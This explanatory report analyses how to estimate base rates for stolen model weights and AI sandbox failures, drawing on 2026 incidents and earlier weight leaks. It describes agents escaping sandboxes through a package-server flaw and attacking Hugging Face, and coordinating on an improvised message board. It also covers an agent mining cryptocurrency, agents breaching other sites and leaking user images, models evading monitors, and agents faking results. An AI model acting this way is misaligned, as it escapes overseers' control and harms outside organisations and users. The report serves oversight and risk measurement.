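# Estimating how often AI containment fails: base rates for stolen model weights and sandbox failures

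## What containment failures are and what a rate of them would measure

AI containment means keeping an AI model and its actions within limits its developer sets. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic store a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, on secured systems to prevent theft. They also run AI agents, which are models connected to tools for executing code and using networks, inside sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. A containment failure occurs when weights leave the developer's control without permission, or when a sandboxed system reaches something its operators meant to block.

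People often defend weight security and sandboxing by pointing to how rarely they have failed. This defence relies on a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, even when nobody calculates it. The meaning of that rate depends on what counts as a failure and what counts as a chance to fail.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state act reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, has so many weights that storing them takes terabytes, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and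 estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which they might infer from the weights. They can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

A developer can close the account of a customer who uses its model over the internet, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer cannot shut off a leaked copy of the weights running on someone else's machine, and anyone who holds a copy can easily make more. RAND called such leaks irreversible and, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, counted at least one, arguably two, among the most capable models of their time. RAND added that once a model is public,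 there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. Only the first public leak of each model is therefore worth counting.

Thefts of weights are easier to count than thefts of the know-how behind a model, because weights form a single digital artifact. The know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of it can leave in a brief conversation. Losing it may hurt a developer badly, but there is often no clear moment of loss, so these thefts belong in a separate count.

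### Why agents run in sandboxes

Ordinary computer security begins by keeping intruders from running code on a machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, points out that operators deliberately let an AI agent run code inside its sandbox, so the remaining question is whether the agent can get out.

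The sandbox matters more in tests of hacking ability. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI explained that it runs such tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. The sandbox has to make up for the missing filters. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) distinguishes inner protections, which training builds into the agent's behaviour, from outer protections, which belong to the environment. It also concludes that the test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. An agent that has to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library may find it easier to escape an average Linux container and read the answers.

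Few sandboxes are fully sealed. OpenAI configured some of its workloads to run with no internet access, while others could install software packages through an internal mirror or fetch web content through a controlled cache. In *What went wrong*, CNN's account of the July incident, Gold quotes no rule that would have required stricter isolation, and she contrasts AI testing with research on dangerous viruses, which is strictly regulated. In practice a sandbox is a list of permissions, so an agent that downloads a file may be using the sandbox properly or breaching it. Anyone counting failures has to know what the operators intended for that particular run.

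### Events that often share one name

Press reports use "leak", "escape" and "breakout" loosely for at least six kinds of event, which differ in who acts, whether the weights move, and which measure of exposure suits them. Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, which can be counted in runs, agent-hours or developer-years. A developer-year is one company holding frontier weights for one year.

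| Event | What happens | Do the weights leave? | Suitable exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | An intruder copies the weights | Yes | Developer-years |
| Leak by an insider or licensed recipient | Someone with permission to hold the weights passes them on | Yes | Developer-years, or holders of copies |
| Self-exfiltration | A model copies its own weights out of its developer's control | Yes | Agent-hours with a possible route to the weights |
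| Sandbox escape | A sandboxed system exploits a flaw in the barrier | Only if it also copies its weights | Runs or agent-hours |
| Open path | A sandboxed system passes through a gap that people left by mistake | Only if it also copies its weights | Runs, grouped by configuration |
| Unauthorised use | Someone uses the model without permission where it sits | No | Accounts or vendors with access |

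The first five are containment failures, but unauthorised use is a breach of access control. In April 2026 a group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for a contractor. Fortune (2026) wrote that the model "was leaked", although its account describes people using the model and mentions no copy of the weights. Anthropic could still shut such users out, whereas the theft of weights is so serious because it is permanent. Counting this episode as a theft would therefore inflate the tally of stolen weights.

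Gaining access to weights is also different from copying them. In early October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, which provides infrastructure for running models, gained access to customers' partially created models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg. It is unconfirmed whether anyone copied the models. A careful tally would list the case as a possible theft and give totals with and without it.

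The distinction between an escape and an open path is harder to maintain. Anthropic drew it in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), contrasting its own case with OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet through a connection that a misconfiguration had left live, after they had been told in their instructions that no connection existed. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, nevertheless wrote that the Claude models "broke out". Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder description, and it concedes that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. The distinction still matters to an estimate because better configuration checks close open paths but leave unknown flaws in place, and more capable models may find more of those flaws.

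Marchand and colleagues use a broader definition, counting an escape whenever the agent reads a file on the host machine from inside its container. Their test set includes both software flaws and misconfigurations. They also cite an episode from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model, in which the model used an exposed management interface to start new containers and read protected files. People had left the interface exposed, but the model still needed some skill to exploit it. An "escape rate" from such a study is therefore not directly comparable with a count of escapes in Anthropic's narrower sense.

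A single case of self-exfiltration could count as both a loss of weights and a sandbox failure, so anyone adding the two counts together would have to remove the duplicate. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for advanced models asks developers to put sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. Anthropic stated that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of the company's three incidents.

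Legal definitions can change a count more than any of this. Under California's SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, an amendment to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A count of critical safety incidents would therefore omit a theft in which the thief kept the weights for years without injuring anyone.

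### Base rate, exposure and reference class

A base rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure in a stated class of cases. If people park 2,000 bicycles at a railway station every day for a year and thieves take 40, the base rate is 2 thefts per 100 bicycle-years. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, here the bicycles parked at that station. An owner who keeps her bicycle in a locked garage should use a different class, and so should the owner of the most expensive bicycle on the rack.

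At the station's rate, an owner who uses it for three months should expect 0.005 thefts. Nearly every owner would still have his bicycle after three months, whether the station was safe or moderately dangerous.

The same choices arise with AI. Five companies that each hold frontier weights for two years supply only ten developer-years of exposure, however careful the companies are. Sandbox records are larger but more varied. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. An office assistant sorting invoices under full safeguards belongs to a different reference class, and pooling the two would make hacking tests look safer than they are.

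### A chance per run and a chance per year

If each run has the same chance *p* of failure, the expected number of failures in *n* runs is *p* × *n*. At a one-in-a-million chance per run, a developer that does ten million runs a year should expect ten failures a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 99.995%. At ten thousand runs a year, the same sandbox would fail about once a century. Yearly risk therefore depends on the number of runs as well as the failure rate per run, and a growing business can face more failures each year even if its sandbox is as secure as before.

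Runs also vary in length. Marchand and colleagues gave their first set of models 2.5 million tokens per run and later models 100 million, and success rose with the budget. When run lengths differ this much, agent-hours are a more consistent unit than runs, though a fast agent still makes more attempts in an hour than a slow one.

The example above assumes that the runs are independent. If they were linked, the expected number of failures would still be ten, but the failures could cluster. A common cause is one fault that produces several failures. If every sandbox shares a software flaw, for example, a developer might see no failures for a long while and then hundreds in a week. In Anthropic's review, six runs went wrong, the company grouped them into three incidents, and all of them stemmed from one misunderstanding with its evaluation partner about internet access. Six, three and one are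 each a defensible numerator over the same 141,006 runs. Using six gives the rate at which runs went wrong. Estimating how often a new arrangement will contain a mistake of this kind requires dividing the single misunderstanding by the number of arrangements instead of the number of runs.

### "It has not happened, so it is unlikely"

The usual argument from experience is that the chance of failure is low because the record is failure-free, meaning that nobody observed a failure during some stretch of exposure. Such a record is always somewhat more probable if the risk is small, so it does support the conclusion, but how strongly depends on the amount of exposure. If one engineer puts the chance of failure at one in a million per run and another puts it at one in ten thousand, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is 99.9% under the first estimate and 90.5% under the second, so seeing them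 is only weak evidence for the first. For 100,000 clean runs, the probabilities are about 90% and less than 0.005%, and the second engineer should abandon the higher estimate.

She might object that failures could have occurred without anybody noticing. The detection probability is the chance that someone finds and counts a failure that occurred. The arithmetic above implicitly set it at 100%, but it can be much lower. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

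It is a mistake to treat a short clean record as proof of safety, or to treat the lack of proof as evidence of danger. A record of 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out a risk of one in ten thousand, but it gives no reason to believe the risk is that high, because a perfectly safe sandbox would have produced the same record. Anyone who thinks the risk is high needs other evidence, such as a test in which agents got out or a known weakness in the barrier. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler avoided both errors when it wrote of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

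Caution is still reasonable when a risk is poorly understood. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models, invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are too limited for a full assessment. This principle is a rule for acting before there is a good estimate, not a way to produce one.

### Who needs the number

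Developers use a failure rate, or an unspoken guess at one, whenever they decide how much access to give an agent. OpenAI wrote that its controls had balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Evaluators, the firms and institutes that build and run tests, need the chance of failure per run for a specific environment with safeguards switched off. An insurer covering a developer would want the yearly number of failures and the cost of each. It would also worry about failures with a common cause, since a flaw in widely used software could bring claims from many clients at once.

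Regulators have begun to ask for some of the information needed to estimate a rate. The European Commission's chapter treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It requests that developers estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk, and it allows them to use probability distributions and aggregate forecasts. Those estimates concern a model's dangers in general, of which containment failure is only one part. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. The act does not require the summary to include the number of runs or developer-years behind the incidents, so readers may be unable to calculate a rate. Forecasters need that exposure data and a definition that settles in advance whether an open path counts as a failure.

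## The record of sandbox failures

During 2026, AI developers, the organisations their agents affected and the press disclosed a series of cases in which an AI system reached a real computer system that its operators had meant to keep it out of. The table below lists the main cases up to the end of November. It excludes failed attempts, attacks on simulated targets and studies in which researchers invited an agent to break out.

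Besides escapes and open paths, the table needs a category for misused access, where operators gave an agent internet access for its task and the agent used it on systems or files they had not meant it to touch. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines in a similar way, into the exploitation of a barrier (OpenAI and Hugging Face), a misconfigured evaluation (Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular), misplaced trust between a sandbox and its host machine, and a controlled study in which Anthropic set bait for its own model. The table omits the last because it was an experiment.

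| Date (2026) | Developer and case | Kind | Who noticed | Delay to discovery | Outside parties affected | Published exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in March | Alibaba, agent in training | Escape or open path | Alibaba's cloud firewall | — | — | — |
| May | OpenAI, training runs | Escape, plus misused access | An internal team, in part | Short for the part it saw | Owners of exposed Hugging Face credentials | — |
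| June | OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | Misused access, as far as is public | Apparently OpenAI | —; 84 days to notify the agency | Services Australia | — |
| 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI, takeover of an internal package server | Escape | OpenAI's monitoring | 1 day to first alert, 9 to recognise the takeover | — | — |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Escape | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 3 days; 11 days | Hugging Face and users of two other services | "Tens of thousands" of agents |
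| 19 July | OpenAI, internal computing cluster | Escape | OpenAI's monitoring | Same day | — | — |
| Disclosed in July | Anthropic, three incidents | Open path | Anthropic's own review | Up to about three months | Three organisations | 141,006 runs |
| July or August | Meta, test by Irregular | — | — | — | At least one organisation | — |
| By September | Google, test by Irregular | — | — | — | — | — |
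| 20 September | OpenAI, training run | Escape | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes | An outside chatbot service | — |
| Notified by 26 September | OpenAI, wider review | Mostly unspecified; some misused access | OpenAI's own review | — | More than 100 organisations | — |

A dash means that none of the accounts cited here gives that detail. The last row overlaps with others because the Australian agency is among the organisations OpenAI notified, so adding up the column of outside parties would result in double counting.

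### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a given software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI's sandbox gave the agents no direct route to the internet, but let them install software through an internal package server. On 8 July, according to OpenAI, agents began to exploit a previously unknown flaw in that server and reached the public internet. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

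The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut the agents off on 13 July and published a disclosure three days later, still not knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received its decisive alert, about agents attacking its own infrastructure, on 19 July, and did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. Discovery therefore took Hugging Face about three days and OpenAI about eleven. An estimate of how well developers monitor their own sandboxes should use the eleven-day figure.

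Besides their activity at Hugging Face, the agents used an account on a storage platform that OpenAI does not name and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the storage platform itself, and Modal confirmed that its isolation had held. The number of affected parties is one, two or three, depending on whether a customer's account counts.

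Four incidents in the table come from a single OpenAI technical report, and all four went through the same package server. In May, agents in training used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of it. In July, after OpenAI had taken that server offline and fixed the known flaws, agents found a new one. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model picked up keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, regained administrator control and spread to other parts of OpenAI's systems.

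OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The break-in at another company may well have been rare, but the step before it, an agent getting past the limits of its sandbox, was not. OpenAI's own timeline shows four containment failures in about eight weeks.

The earlier failures also helped to cause the later ones, so the four were not independent draws from a constant rate. OpenAI reported that it had trained the July agents while other agents were already leaving each other messages and getting online through the server. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and the company found that significant unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the model.

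### What 700 agents out of 1,200 can and cannot show

OpenAI let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, inspect the agents' records for the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the improvised message board on which the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

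METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them, or 58%, had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The share of all OpenAI's agents that took part was much smaller, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never found the board. That share would be about 3.5% if the total was 20,000 and under 0.8% if it was 90,000. METR could not publish the exact total because OpenAI withheld some quantities as commercially sensitive.

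Nor is 58% the chance that an agent joins in when it has the opportunity. Many of the 1,200 used the board at times when no attack was under way. METR identified 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of those joined. The three percentages answer different questions:

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack | What the share describes |
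|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Roughly 1% to 4% | How common the behaviour was across the whole test |
| Agents that used the message board | 58% | Involvement among agents in contact with each other |
| Agents on the board well before the attack and active during it | Over 90% | How readily agents followed once others had started |

None of the shares is a rate of containment failure. The agents did not act independently, so the usual 95% margin of error for 700 out of 1,200, about three percentage points around 58%, does not apply. METR's timeline shows participation at around 20% until one agent proved that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then climbed to over 90%, as hundreds of agents dropped other work because of that discovery. If that agent had failed, the count might have stayed far lower, and no margin of error calculated from 1,200 agents would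 have covered the difference.

The agents' attack also ended for a shared reason. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR believes an outside process killed them but does not know which one. If this had happened two days earlier, there might have been no attack to count.

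The agents' actions had several shared causes. The agents used the same package server and, through it, a message board. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same highly persistent research model. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents with the most room to keep reasoning were also more likely to take part. An estimate of how often sandboxes fail would therefore count the case as one incident, or at most a handful if it counts each flaw separately.

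Counting other units gives different totals. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That number is useful for planning how many staff an investigation needs. The word "run" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one agent's attempt at one task or a whole experiment with thousands of agents. About 700 runs went wrong in July by the first meaning, but only a few by the second. The numerator and denominator of a rate must use the same unit, so one incident should be divided by the number of comparable experiments, and 700 agents by the number of agents launched.

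Even METR's counts are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and some of the errors those agents made went unnoticed for some time. METR estimated that its data covered a little over 90% of the studied agents' activity on the board. The errors and missing data could change the count of 700 somewhat, but they hardly affect the count of one. METR's agreed questions also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so the most detailed study in the record gives no frequency.

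### Three developers and one testing partner

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during tests by Irregular, which evaluates the security risks of AI models. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in July and August, presumably one at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Meta. These cases involve three developers but only two organizations that set up the tests, since OpenAI ran its own and Irregular was involved in the rest. Cross's total doesn't include Google, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg report, lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models had caused breaches in recent months.

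Counting by cause could reduce the total further. Anthropic's three incidents all came from one misunderstanding with its partner, which ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* treats as a plain misconfiguration. If the same misunderstanding also caused the Meta and Google cases, a single mistake produced failures at three companies. There were at least three mistakes if Irregular or its clients made a new one each time. The shared tester makes a single mistake plausible but does not establish it.

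Whether breaches share a cause matters for prediction, and a count of breaches doesn't show this. Suppose a testing firm sets up 20 environments a year and agents get out of five of them. If all five used one faulty template, correcting it removes the whole problem, and the past rate of 25% is a poor guide to next year. If five people each made a different mistake, correcting those mistakes leaves the underlying habit in place, and a similar number of breaches may follow.

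For a developer that builds its own environments, failures at three of Irregular's clients are weak evidence, much weaker than failures at three unconnected companies would be.

One developer's failure can also contribute to another's without a shared contractor. OpenAI reported that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, one of its models with open internet access reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

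### Failures during training

Most of the publicity concerned hacking tests, but the Alibaba case and OpenAI's September case both happened during agent training. This affects how many opportunities there are for a failure, because training involves enormous numbers of attempts, many of them at tasks unrelated to security.

Alibaba's case reached the press in March 2026. According to the company's technical report on ROME, an agent it was training for software work, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration fault or an outside intruder, but after comparing the alerts with training records, they concluded that the agent had opened a connection to an outside address and used some of the computing power to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do either. The outside connection is a containment failure, but a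 strict count would exclude the mining because it misused machines the agent already had access to.

OpenAI's September case was smaller, and its timeline is much better documented. On 20 September, a research model found a route past the network filters in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The Straits Times reports that it sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Engineers stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

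The table lists this as an escape because the agent got around a working filter. OpenAI called the weakness a "gap", and someone who reserves "escape" for software flaws would class it as an open path. Either way, it belongs in the count because the environment was meant to be sealed and was not, even though asking a chatbot about France harmed nobody.

The three times in this case also belong in separate columns, because press accounts of "delay" may refer to any of them. Detection took 15 minutes, human acknowledgement took three more minutes, and stopping the run took hours.

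### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's wider review

After July, OpenAI began to search its past records for similar behaviour. The most serious result that became public was a June breach in Australia, in which OpenAI's agents entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI may have discovered the breach sooner, since it may not have told the agency on the day it found out.

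How the agents reached the portal also affects the classification. If their sandbox allowed web browsing, it worked as configured, and the failure was in how the agents used that access. If the task had required isolation, the same event was also an escape or an open path. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of problem across its review. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* quotes the company as saying that some models had used internet access in unintended ways and that others, in retrospect, had lacked the ideal restrictions.

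Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies. This is not a count of sandbox failures, because one agent can visit many websites and many agents can visit the same one. OpenAI also stated that not every case was a serious breach. Its agents had reached the sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education, but the information they obtained there was public. In some cases agents bypassed a site's security measures, which is improper even when the data are public.

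The same review found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and posted it elsewhere. These cases do not fit the table's categories well, because those categories describe an agent reaching a place it should not reach, while here the agent sent private material out. A full account of containment would need a column for such leaks. For now, the 53 cases should be counted separately from breached systems, and they do not necessarily reflect 53 separate faults.

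In November the state of California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). A plaintiff has reason to define "lost control" broadly, and a defendant narrowly. If the case produces dated records of the 80 episodes, they could become the longest single list in this field. Until then the figure cannot be added to the table, because some of the episodes may already be in it.

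### The "tens of thousands of incidents"

On 26 September several outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The claim comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story that relied on unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware repeated the number and credited Axios, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

Mills describes incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". Her examples include escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites, but also creating message boards, bypassing guardrails, self-prompting and trying to avoid monitors. The total includes failed attempts, as well as incidents from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The sources expected the total to grow.

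The figure is therefore not a count of sandbox failures, and there is no way to tell from it how many it includes. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face case could add one incident to the total, 700 if each attacking agent counts, or 1,200 if joining the message board was enough. If investigators counted recorded events, that case alone would add more than 17,000 and could make up much of the total.

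Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour can add up to tens of thousands of incidents. This holds only if the percentage is not very small or the number of runs is very large. Her example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial test where escape was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, 500,000 runs would yield 7,500 attempts, and reaching 20,000 would take more than 1.3 million runs. Broad definitions of bad behaviour, several problematic steps per run, or far more than hundreds of thousands of runs would each explain the higher total, but it is unclear from the story which applies.

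METR had documented a smaller total, 44 incidents, by the time it called for independent investigations after the July attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these include agents that broke out of test environments, but also agents that acted against their users' intentions or faked their results. An agent can fake a result without leaving its sandbox, so the total is too broad for calculating a rate of containment failure. But each case is documented, and 44 are few enough to sort by hand, unlike the tens of thousands.

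### Missing exposure figures

Only the Anthropic row of the table has an exact denominator, because Anthropic published the number of runs it reviewed. For the Hugging Face case, only a rough order of magnitude is available; the exact figure exists but has been withheld. OpenAI said its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data. This indicates how much work the review took, but it cannot be converted into runs or agent-hours. Longer transcripts take up more space without offering proportionately more chances to escape.

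Without the number of runs, the September case is consistent with almost any failure rate. If OpenAI had conducted 10,000 comparable training runs, one failure would suggest a rate of around one in ten thousand; if it had conducted ten million, the rate would be a thousand times lower. Developers must already have this number in their logs, and could publish it as a broad range if the exact figure is commercially sensitive.

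Comparisons between developers are also unreliable. OpenAI has the most rows in the table, but it also searched its records extensively and let outsiders examine some of them. A developer that never looked would have a shorter list. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that similar incidents had happened before without anyone disclosing them. He spoke as the head of a victim company, and his statement is hard to check, but nothing in the public record contradicts it. A developer may be absent from the table because it contains its agents well, makes little use of risky ones, or hasn't disclosed its incidents.

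Developers could fill several smaller gaps with little effort. Some of the organisations OpenAI notified asked it not to name them, which is reasonable, but a developer could still publish the date of each failure, the date of discovery, the kind of barrier involved and whether another case had the same cause. Readers could then remove duplicates and group linked cases. Reconstructing incidents instead takes much more work. METR's reconstruction of one week of one incident took three people six days on site and about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

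## The record of stolen and leaked model weights

The public record contains far fewer losses of model weights than sandbox failures. The main cases are a breach at the story and image service NovelAI in 2022, the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023, and the leak of a model from Mistral in 2024. The October 2026 intrusion at Fireworks AI is a possible fourth.

| Case | Route | People with access | Time to discovery | Owner's confirmation |
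|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Breach of the company's systems | — | — | Takedown notice; loss of weights probable |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Upload of a copy shared for research | Approved researchers, officials and members of civil society | Public at once, a week after the announcement | Meta did not deny it |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Staff at a few customers | — | Chief executive confirmed it |
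| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Intrusion at a hosting provider | — | — | Copying unconfirmed |

A dash means that none of the accounts cited here gives that detail.

### NovelAI

NovelAI sells access to models that write stories and draw pictures. A Wikipedia article mirrored at iiab.live dates a breach at NovelAI to 6 October 2022 and describes the leaked material as source code. The evidence that weights also leaked is weaker. A post in a Hugging Face forum, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a copyright complaint to Google dated 12 November 2022. In the complaint, Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, objects to people distributing its leaked checkpoint files, which store a model's weights. Other forum users dismissed the post as spam, but it gives the numbers of two entries in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, so its claim can be checked.

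GitHub (2022), the code-hosting site, also published a takedown notice from NovelAI, dated 30 November. NovelAI was therefore still trying to remove copies of its material eight weeks after the breach, though it could have sent the notice over leaked source code alone. The loss of weights is best counted as probable. NovelAI built its image service on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so anyone who took the files would have gained little beyond NovelAI's additional training.

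### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (Vincent, 2023) reports that the model appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan a week later. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly as torrents. Users pass these files directly between their own computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

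Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it, and it defended its practice of sharing models with researchers. This falls short of an admission, but that hardly matters here because anyone could download and run the files. The origin of the uploaded copy is less clear. An approved recipient may have posted it, or someone may have taken it from a recipient. Either way, the leak belongs in the reference class of weights that a developer has shared with outsiders.

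For this class, the number of recipients is a better measure of exposure than developer-years. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the weights on within a year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 0.5% with five recipients, 39% with 500, and over 99% with 5,000. Careful vetting lowers each recipient's chance of leaking the weights, but adding enough recipients can cancel out that gain.

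### Mistral

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online with no identified maker. The Decoder reported that it beat Mistral's strongest commercial model in some tests, and every model except GPT-4 in one. Some users, VentureBeat reported, suspected Mistral of releasing it covertly as a stunt. Others suspected an employee or a customer of leaking it.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. All three outlets rely on this one post, but it comes from the model's owner and leaves little doubt about how the weights leaked. Mensch did not say when the employee copied the files, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the leak went unnoticed.

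Quantising a model means storing each weight in fewer bits. Miqu has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed copy is somewhat less accurate but much easier to move, and leaking it still counts as a loss of weights. Mistral had trained the model on top of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the result "quite openly". The case is therefore good evidence about what happens when a company shares weights with customers, but it reveals little about how well Mistral guards models it doesn't share.

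### Near cases in which the weights stayed put

Several well-known security failures at AI companies involved no loss of weights. They show that attackers and insiders can get past some of a developer's defences, but including them in the tally would mix different kinds of loss.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took documents rather than model weights. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In a letter to AI companies, a group of US senators compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Someone with Google's chip designs would still have to build the chips and train a model.

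The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The intrusion took place in 2023, more than a year before the public learned of it.

In other cases, outsiders could use a model without copying it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee at xAI had left an access key in a public code repository. The key gave access to private models that xAI appeared to have customised to work with internal data from Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla. Anyone who found the key could send questions to the models, but the weights remained on xAI's servers and xAI could cancel the key.

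The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was of the same kind. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* says Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". A member of the group using the model had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when the story broke. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies could probably reach it. He considered a leak nearly inevitable.

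Lindner's reasoning matches the arithmetic for LLaMA. But Meta's recipients held the weights and Anthropic's partners did not, so only Meta's list of recipients can be used to measure how exposed the weights were to theft or leaks.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the practice people most often call theft even though it doesn't involve taking a model's weights. A company sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the rival model's abilities, but it has its own weights, and the company never obtains the original ones.

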